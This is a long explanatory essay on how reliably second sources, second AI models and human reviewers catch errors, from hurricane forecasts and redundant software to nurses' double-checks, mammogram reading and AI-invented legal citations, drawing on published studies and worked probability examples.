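Forecasts can be steady without losing much accuracy. In the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts four and five days ahead were steadier than the GFS, the European and British models and the corrected blend, and also had smaller errors. Researchers could smooth DeepMind's tracks until they changed as little from one forecast to the next as the official ones, then compare the errors again. If DeepMind's errors were still clearly smaller, caution would not explain why forecasters did worse.

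### Deciding which guidance to trust

Forecasters do not seem to reject guidance just because it comes from AI. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use*, interviewed 29 US forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. They randomly assigned forecasters to hear a new product described either as AI or only as new guidance. The AI label did not make forecasters think less of the product, and it made some more excited about it. Most forecasters were tentatively open to using AI, though some worried it would replace them. Some cared little about how developers had built a product as long as its predictions were good.

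Sixteen of these interviews also appear in Cains, Wirz and colleagues' *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Those forecasters examined unfamiliar AI guidance about hail or storm type, along with information about its training, past accuracy and developers. Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters come to trust guidance over time, not when they first see it. This fits the Hurricane Center's gradual adoption of DeepMind's model. But the interviews cover forecasters' opinions of guidance, so they are weak evidence of how well forecasters would notice a bad prediction.

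Noticing a mistake may be harder with an AI model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, who says it makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable" not to know why a model gets the right answer. A forecaster who knows how a physics-based model handles a certain kind of storm may be able to anticipate its mistake. With an AI model, she has to rely more on its past scores, and the scores for DeepMind's model cover only two seasons of official use.

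Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, shows that forecasters can disregard a badly wrong model. The GFS model kept predicting that the storm would turn out to sea, and the model's average five-day track error was more than 500 miles, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here’s What That Means*. NOAA slides show that the official forecast's five-day error was about half the average for the previous five years, which works out at roughly 105 miles. DeepMind's predictions were as good as the official forecast or slightly better.

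The forecasters clearly didn't follow the GFS, but they also had better models that contradicted it. An experimenter could measure how well forecasters resist faulty guidance by giving them data from past storms, replacing one model's track with a wrong one for half of the group, and seeing how far that half's forecasts moved towards it. The experimenter could then repeat the test with two or three models wrong in the same way.

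For Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, DeepMind's model correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, while the conventional models initially pointed much further west, towards Louisiana. According to Lowry, the American and European physics-based systems both predicted a landfall too far west and at least a day too late. A forecaster who followed most of the familiar models would have chosen the wrong track.

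## When the sources share the same error

Comparing the American and European models would have done little to expose their shared error about Hurricane Isaias. Agreement between sources usually makes people more confident in an answer, but the more likely the second source was to agree even if the first was wrong, the less their confidence should rise.

Suppose a language model gives doctors drug doses, and 90% of the doses are right. A doctor looks one up on a website that confirms 95% of right doses. If the website also confirms 5% of wrong doses, finding a match raises the chance that the dose is right from 90% to 99.4%. If the website confirms 80% of wrong doses, perhaps because the model learned them there, the chance rises only to 91.4%, and the doctor can't tell from the match alone which case applies.

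A common origin can make disagreement impossible. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes software for analysing a satellite catalogue that used two calculations to check each other. Both imported the same table of what the catalogue's status codes meant, so they always agreed about a code, even when the table was wrong. Whoever made the table had guessed some meanings from the data and got them wrong. Reading the catalogue's own definitions helped expose the mistakes.

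### Why separate sources fail on the same cases

Two sources with nothing in common can still make errors on the same cases, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequences in 1985 for pairs of computer programs written by separate teams. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the 1985 result, which also applies to a machine and the person checking it.

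For any given case, let *m* be the chance that the machine is wrong and *h* the chance that the checker would miss the error. If the two work separately, the chance that both fail on that case is *m* × *h*. Across all cases, *m* has an average *M* and *h* has an average *H*. Write *m* = *M* + *a* and *h* = *H* + *b*, where *a* and *b* measure how much harder than average the case is for the machine and for the checker. Then:

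*m* × *h* = *MH* + *Mb* + *Ha* + *ab*

Over all cases, *a* and *b* each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The average of *ab* is the covariance of *m* and *h*, which leaves:

chance that both fail = *M* × *H* + covariance of *m* and *h*

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the checker. Eckhardt and Lee considered two programs produced in the same way, for which *m* and *h* are equal in every case. The covariance is then the variance of *m*, which is positive unless every case is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller extended the result to programs produced by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. The covariance can then be smaller, or even negative if the cases that are hard for one program tend to be easy for the other.

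In this example, one case in ten is hard for both the machine and the checker:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Machine is wrong | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Checker would miss an error | 10% | 70% | 16% |
| Machine errors per 10,000 cases | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Errors the checker misses | 9 | 210 | 219 |

If the failures were independent, human checking would miss 16% of the machine's errors, or about 62. It actually misses 219, or 56%. The covariance is 0.0157, more than twice the product of the two average failure rates (0.0062).

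Testing a checker with planted errors can therefore overstate how many real errors the checker catches. This checker would catch 84% of errors planted in randomly chosen cases, but only 44% of the errors the machine really makes, because most of those are in the hard cases.

Perfect attention to the easy cases would catch only nine of the 219 missed errors. A different checker who misses 25% of errors in both easy and hard cases would do worse in the experimenter's test but miss only about 98 of the machine's errors.

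The formula assumes that the machine's answer does not change how well the checker does on a given case. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this kind of modelling to people who use a computer's advice. The assumption is doubtful there because seeing the advice can sway their judgement. Two human checkers can also influence each other. In either case, the influence adds to any errors the two sources already share.

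### Twenty-seven programs and three speed probes

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The researchers ran each program on a million test cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

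Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed in the same test 1,255 times. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had been told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. These are natural mistakes for somebody who knows some geometry, so a second person with the same training is a poor safeguard against them.

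The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and it doesn't show that voting is useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that systems of three programs, in which at least two had to be right, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the test with 48 programs written by AI agents. More than one program failed in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently, even though they were written with different agents, models and programming languages.

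Physical instruments can fail together too. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 flew through an area of storms. Its three airspeed probes were of the same design. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals blocked the probes and made the speed readings temporarily unreliable.

The A330's computers compare the three speeds and reject one that differs too much from the other two. This protects against a single broken probe, but if two probes ice up in the same way, the computers can reject the correct reading from the third. As a partial safeguard, the computers also react if the speed they have selected drops implausibly fast. On flight 447 the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. The pilot at the controls raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. The crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board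 died.

The shared error started this sequence but doesn't fully explain the crash. The speed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, and the aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The crew could have used the standard nose angle and engine power for unreliable airspeed, which don't depend on the probes, but the BEA found that they did not apply this procedure. A fourth probe of the same design would probably have iced up too.

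### How much several sources are worth

When sources give numbers, such as estimates of a patient's risk, a formula shows how much their shared errors reduce the value of averaging them. Suppose each of *k* estimates has the same error variance, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average's error is then (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) ÷ *k* times that of a single estimate. With *n* independent estimates it would be 1 ÷ *n* times. Setting these equal gives the effective number of sources:

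*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Five sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are worth about one and a half independent ones, and adding more like them would never bring the total to two. This is one reason blends of weather models benefit from a model built differently.

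A correlation of 0.6 between errors is realistic for some language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* (2026) covers small models making rough estimates of quantities. In three of four settings, the correlation was about 0.6 between the errors of different models and about 0.9 between the errors of two answers from the same model. Asking one model five times in those settings would therefore be barely more useful than asking it once. In the fourth setting, the correlations were about 0.4 and 0.7.

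Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula, which he credits to the statistician Leslie Kish, to nine language models from seven model families. Each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

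When all nine models agreed, they were still right 90.9% of the time, far more often than any single model was overall. But independent judges this accurate would almost never have all been wrong together. Some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagreed about these sentences.

The effective number doesn't reliably predict whether all the sources will fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examines 67 leading models and points out that correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine this. On a maths test, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times the share predicted from those correlations. On a graduate-level science test, however, each of the 130 questions that all 52 models answered got a correct answer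 from at least one of them.

One right answer among several helps a user little unless the user can tell which one it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### When language models choose the same wrong answer

When two models are both wrong about a question, it is more dangerous if they give the same answer, because a user who compares them will notice a conflict only if their answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using results for hundreds of models from two public leaderboards.

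On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but models from different companies could also make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

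More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared each model only with models from other developers, so the trend isn't just caused by companies releasing several versions of one model.

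Even if better models share a larger fraction of their errors, they can produce fewer shared errors in total. Suppose two models each err on 20% of questions, half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer in half of those cases. They then agree on a wrong answer 5% of the time. If both improve to a 4% error rate, they agree on a wrong answer only 4% of the time even if they make exactly the same mistakes. But in that case a user who compares the improved models would catch none of their errors, whereas comparing the old ones exposed three-quarters of each model's errors.

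Some of the measured agreement among models comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models in a comparison got wrong. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did on six others. In some cases, the models agreed because the question or its official answer was flawed. Multiple-choice questions also give every model the same tempting wrong option, so models might agree less in free text.

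How hard people find a question seems to explain little of the overlap in models' errors. In Kohli's experiment, human disagreement about each item accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, or 14% with a finer grouping. If models often share mistakes on questions that people don't find especially hard, a knowledgeable person could check a language model better than another language model could. That advantage would shrink if reading the model's answer first swayed the person's judgment.

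Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups of models selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups' majority votes produced fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, by about 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

### What a second model adds as a checker

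A hospital could have a second language model check every letter before a doctor sees it. The second model's accuracy may matter more than whether it comes from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. Their formula is the covariance result again, for two checkers that accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*:

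both accept a false claim = *pq* + ρ × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

Suppose each checker accepts 25% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both then accept 13% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each checker accepts only 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8%.

The experiment gave similar results. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

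They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A user can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them. This method detects only contradictions, so it misses a false answer that both models give consistently.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested longer texts by planting 150 errors in 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by one model. Two reviews by that model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%, but still missed more than four errors in ten.

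The gain may have come from the other model's ability rather than from its being a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model. Review by a cheaper outside model was no better than the original model's review of its own work.

Asking the same model a different question can also help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), giving open models a set of narrow checking instructions improved their accuracy at judging proofs by up to 9.1%. In some cases, small models then performed as well as the best ones.

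Language models that check other tools' work can show something like automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models audit software for security flaws and gave them notes that appeared to come from a code-analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances, for example that the code checked a value at a particular line when it didn't. Others were false alarms about checks that were actually there. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

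False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. For one model, the share fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and they raised that model's accuracy on safe code from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The assurances hardly affected two models that flagged most code as dangerous anyway, but the overall pattern held in a later test of seven more models.

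As with the radiologists, a false alarm directs the checker to a particular place, while a false assurance gives them a reason to stop looking.

Instructions to be careful with the notes did not reliably help. A separate step in which the model checked each note against the code, followed by an audit that showed which notes had failed, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

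### When the reference work has the error too

People who doubt a chatbot often turn to a search engine, but its results may also include text written by a language model. In 2023, Ars Technica reported that Google was telling users that eggs can be melted, a claim it had taken from an answer written by a language model on Quora, a question-and-answer site. Someone who asked a chatbot about melting eggs and then searched the web could have found the same false claim twice, both times written by a language model.

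Reference works can also contain AI-generated text. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) used detection software that flagged more than 5% of new English articles created in August 2024 as AI-generated. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles written before modern chatbots existed. AI-generated text can be accurate, but a reader who uses such an article to check a chatbot's answer may be comparing one model's output with another's.

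Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced one false term, "vegetative electron microscopy", through most of this route in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025). The term appears in published research, but it is not a real technique.

The oldest source found was a pair of 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. During digitisation, the software read across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The printed pages were correct, but the digital text named a technique that nobody had used.

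The phrase appeared again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, this time probably because of a translation error. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common method. Two unrelated accidents had produced the same phrase in the scientific literature.

Language models then learned the phrase. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. Two older models, BERT and GPT-2, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in later models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers think the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

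By early 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase. It isn't clear how many of their writers had used AI, and some may have copied an earlier paper or made the translation error themselves. The publisher Elsevier first defended the term in one of its papers, then issued a correction.

A student who saw the phrase in a chatbot's answer could have asked another company's model and found papers from established publishers on Google Scholar, and both checks might have supported the phrase. Looking at the scanned page from the 1950s or asking a microscopist which instrument the technique uses would have exposed the original mistake.

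### When a second source is informative

A second source is most useful when it draws on different data, uses a different method, and reaches its answer without access to the first.

Checking against a separate source matters most when the error might be in the material the AI worked from. Suppose an AI scribe transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and writes the wrong dose in a clinic letter. A second model that compares the letter with the same transcript will miss the error because the two match. The pharmacy's record of what the patient takes could reveal the mistake, unless somebody has already updated it from the letter.

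A source with the same data as the AI is still worth consulting if the error might have arisen after the AI received that data. If the transcript is right and the scribe left an allergy out of the letter, comparing the two will show the omission. Similarly, when an AI answer cites a web page, opening the page can show whether the answer matches it, but not whether the page is correct.

A different method can help even when the data are the same. A second doctor who adds up the same column of fluid volumes may repeat the first doctor's mistake, but weighing the patient checks the total differently. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even instruments built on different physical principles may share design faults. Using a different method is therefore a reason to expect fewer shared errors, but the number of shared errors still needs to be measured.

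Hiding the first answer from the checker often takes little effort. A doctor can write down the dose she expects before opening the AI's draft, and a hospital can send the second model the patient's record without the first model's conclusion. But a checker who never sees the draft can't notice that it contains an invented diagnosis, so someone still has to compare the draft with the checker's answer afterwards.

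A second source that differs from the AI tool is still a poor check if it is usually wrong. Littlewood and colleagues point out that two very different programs can fail together more often than two similar ones if one of the different programs is unreliable enough. A hospital choosing a second source could collect 100 errors its AI tool has made and count how many the source repeats.

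## Adding a second human checker

People often respond to a serious mistake by having a second person check the work. If two checkers each miss 40% of a machine's errors and their misses are independent, together they should miss 16%. A third checker like them would lower that to about 6%. Real pairs will miss more if both partners find the same errors hard to see, as the covariance formula describes, or if sharing the job makes each of them less careful.

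A second checker stops helping only if both partners become much less careful. In this example, if their misses are independent, each partner's miss rate would have to rise from 40% to 63% before the pair did no better than one person working alone, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. A smaller proportional loss is enough when people already do well alone. If a lone checker misses 10% of errors, the benefit disappears once each partner misses 32%, which means each catches about a quarter fewer errors than before.

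### Forty-eight crews and forty-eight people alone

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. The 144 students used the same flight simulation as the earlier group of eighty. Over four flights, the automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. In each crew, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped monitor the displays while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

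The crews made no fewer omission or commission errors than the individuals. Across both groups, the averages were 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six.

If people working alone missed about 1.85 of the six unannounced events, two partners working independently would together have missed about 0.6. Given how widely the scores varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gap that large, but it could easily have missed a gap of half an error. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the prediction that partners miss events independently, but much weaker evidence that a second person adds nothing. The multiplication problems may also have made some co-pilots monitor less well than they could have.

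The experiment also tested three kinds of training, described in Skitka's report to NASA.

| What students learned before flying | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must verify the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| What omission and commission errors are, how to avoid them, and that they must verify | 2.59 |

Only the students who learned about the errors did significantly better than the others, and they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because nothing showed the students where to look, as with the cancers that software left unmarked.

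Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which made no difference. The word appeared whether a directive was right or wrong, so it gave them no reason to check any particular one more carefully.

A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots. But it had no comparison group of pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot prevents some of these errors.

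### Why a partner can make people check less

Before the experiment, Skitka had reasons to expect either result. People often work harder on simple tasks when others are present. But psychologists have also documented social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, groups of three watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

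Social loafing is worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner seems to be doing well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. A second check often meets all three conditions.

Experiments in Berlin by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) tested whether people put in less effort when they share the job of monitoring a machine. People who thought a partner was monitoring the same process cross-checked it less than people working alone, and were more likely to make omission errors. The people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done little better.

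Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how much two partners checked between them. Their 36 participants monitored an automated process in a simulated chemical plant while doing two other jobs. To check one of the machine's diagnoses fully, they had to click on two readings. Half worked alone. The researchers told the others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same process and that only the team's performance would count. Partners could not see each other's screens and were not allowed to talk.

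| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |

If partners had each checked as many diagnoses as people working alone, and had chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137 between them.

The pairs' total was not significantly higher than 112, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 people. Pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone. That improvement would be worthwhile if it held up, but the pairs' lead had almost vanished by the end of the 48-minute session. The machine never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked its diagnoses but not how often they caught errors.

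In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the monitoring with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer of the machine's failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone. If partners' misses were independent, a 25% drop would cancel the benefit of a second checker only if people working alone found at least 89% of the failures. If they found fewer, partners must also have tended to miss the same ones. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance each did about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

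A checker who can see a colleague's verdict has another reason to check less carefully. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who saw that the first made almost no errors checked less over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

*Lean back or lean in?* then replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some saw marks, which they believed a robot had made, on 91 of the 96 defects. These students found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, while students who saw no marks found 4.2 of the same five. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each picture, so the students who saw marks probably looked in the right places but paid less attention.

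The robot and a student together still found about 94 of the 96 defects. A student working alone would have found about 81, if the rate for those five defects applied to all 96. Loafing raised the number of defects the team missed from about one to about two, a small loss compared with the benefit of having two inspectors.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, four of which were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None of the nine found that two people detected more errors than one. Several are probably the crew and chemical-plant experiments described above, so the review adds less new evidence than its conclusion suggests.

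### Nurses checking each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double-check, each nurse works out separately whether the drug, dose and patient are right. In a primed check, one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by reading out the dose and asking for confirmation.

A colleague has not cross-checked the dose if she hears it read out and nods without comparing it with the prescription, the label or her own knowledge.

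In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for only 1% (36 doses). The rest had an incomplete check or none.

Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower for double-checked doses, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a complete double-check, which made it hard to detect a moderate benefit. Just 36 checks were independent, which is far too few to show whether independence helps.

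Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for about a quarter. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help because something seems odd may get a more attentive check than one who asks because the rules require it. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 double-checked doses.

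Other studies give mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it, or 29% lower with double-checking. The trial relied partly on staff to report errors, so its counts were probably too low.

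The review also covers a simulation in which researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, for pairs of nurses to find. A third of the pairs who had to double-check found the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who did not. All the double-checking pairs found the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. However, only the double-checking group gave insulin, and nurses may simply be more careful with it.

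According to Koyama, the review's lead author, some junior nurses in that simulation did not correct a more senior colleague's error. A second checker can therefore find a mistake and still fail to stop it. In the earlier formula, this lowers *a*, the chance that a checker acts on a mistake they find.

A second checker may not notice an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught when they double-checked the medicine. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step without noticing the error.

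In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms, or the lack of a second nurse. They also warned that a record of a completed double-check does not show that the check was independent.

An independent check by a second nurse seems to catch some errors that a nurse working alone would miss. In a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, nurses checking alone caught 66% of planted errors and pairs making independent checks caught 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%.

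Almost all of the benefit went to experienced nurses, whose catch rate rose from 63% alone to 83% with an independent double-check, close to the 86% expected if the two checkers missed errors independently. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% with an independent double-check, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did worse as the first of two checkers than when checking alone, which suggests they were relying on the second checker. Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

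### Two readers in breast screening

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. In a 2008 review that combined the available studies, Taylor and Potts found that two readers with this kind of arbitration detected more cancers than one reader (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 1.02 to 1.15) and called back fewer women overall (0.92 to 0.96).

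A second reader increases the number of cancers found. If each reader alone finds 80% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they would find 96%, a fifth more than one reader. The actual gain is smaller because some cancers are too faint for either reader to see, and because arbitration can wrongly dismiss a cancer that only one reader spotted.

Screening avoids some of the conditions that encourage loafing. Both readers record a verdict on every mammogram, so a programme can compare each reader's record with the cancers found later. A reader who leaves the hard work to her partner risks a visibly poor record. In some clinics, though, the second reader can see the first one's verdict, so the readings are not independent.

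A second reading takes a lot of specialists' time, so researchers have tested whether AI can replace one of the readers. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system assessed mammograms from 55,581 women. The researchers compared how many cancers different combinations of the radiologists and the AI would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
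| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist found 15 cancers that the AI had missed, and a second found eight more. These figures exclude any cancers that all three missed, but they show that an extra checker can be useful even when they find fewer than the previous one.

The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those the AI rated high-risk. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the AI group had 44% fewer readings. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, some of which screening had missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 versus 1.76 per 1,000 women).

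The radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks, so the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from people correcting the AI and how much from the AI pointing out cancers. The trial is strong evidence that a good AI system can take over much of a second reader's work, but it doesn't measure the remaining reader's catch rate.

### Invented citations that passed several professionals

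Language models sometimes invent court cases and academic papers. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually identify an invented case within minutes, yet in some instances several professionals have missed the same one.

The 2023 decision in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how two New York lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the document, and Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for flow and large grammatical errors. LoDuca did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. The airline's lawyers then reported that they could not find the cases.

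Larger teams have made the same mistake. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two cited cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look up the cases.

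A judge can miss invented cases too. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund the Australian government part of the A$440,000 cost of a report. The report cited academic work that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A researcher at the University of Sydney noticed the problems after the government published the report. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model.

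We can learn more from these cases about which step failed than about how often it fails. In *Mata* and *Lacey*, the lawyers never looked up the cited cases, so adding another lawyer who read only for style would not have helped.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of more than a thousand court cases involving material invented by AI. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so no second professional had checked their filings. The database leaves out invented citations that a colleague removed before filing or that nobody noticed. It could grow because checking is getting worse, because more people are using AI, or because judges are looking harder.

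Even a complete search of published documents would not give a catch rate, because it would miss the errors that reviewers caught before publication. In January 2026, TechCrunch reported that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The scan found 100 invented citations in 51 papers, about 1% of the total. The reviewers' catch rate would be 50% if they had rejected another 51 submissions for invented citations, and zero if they had rejected none. To measure its catch rate, a conference or law firm would have to record the invented citations its reviewers found, then search the documents they approved for any they had missed.

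## What raises the share of errors caught

Adding a second reviewer is expensive, so it makes sense to first ask how one reviewer could catch more of the AI's errors. That depends on which step is failing. A clearer patient chart won't help if doctors sign AI-written letters without opening it, and telling doctors to open the chart more often won't help much if they already open it but miss where it contradicts the letter.

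### Getting people to check

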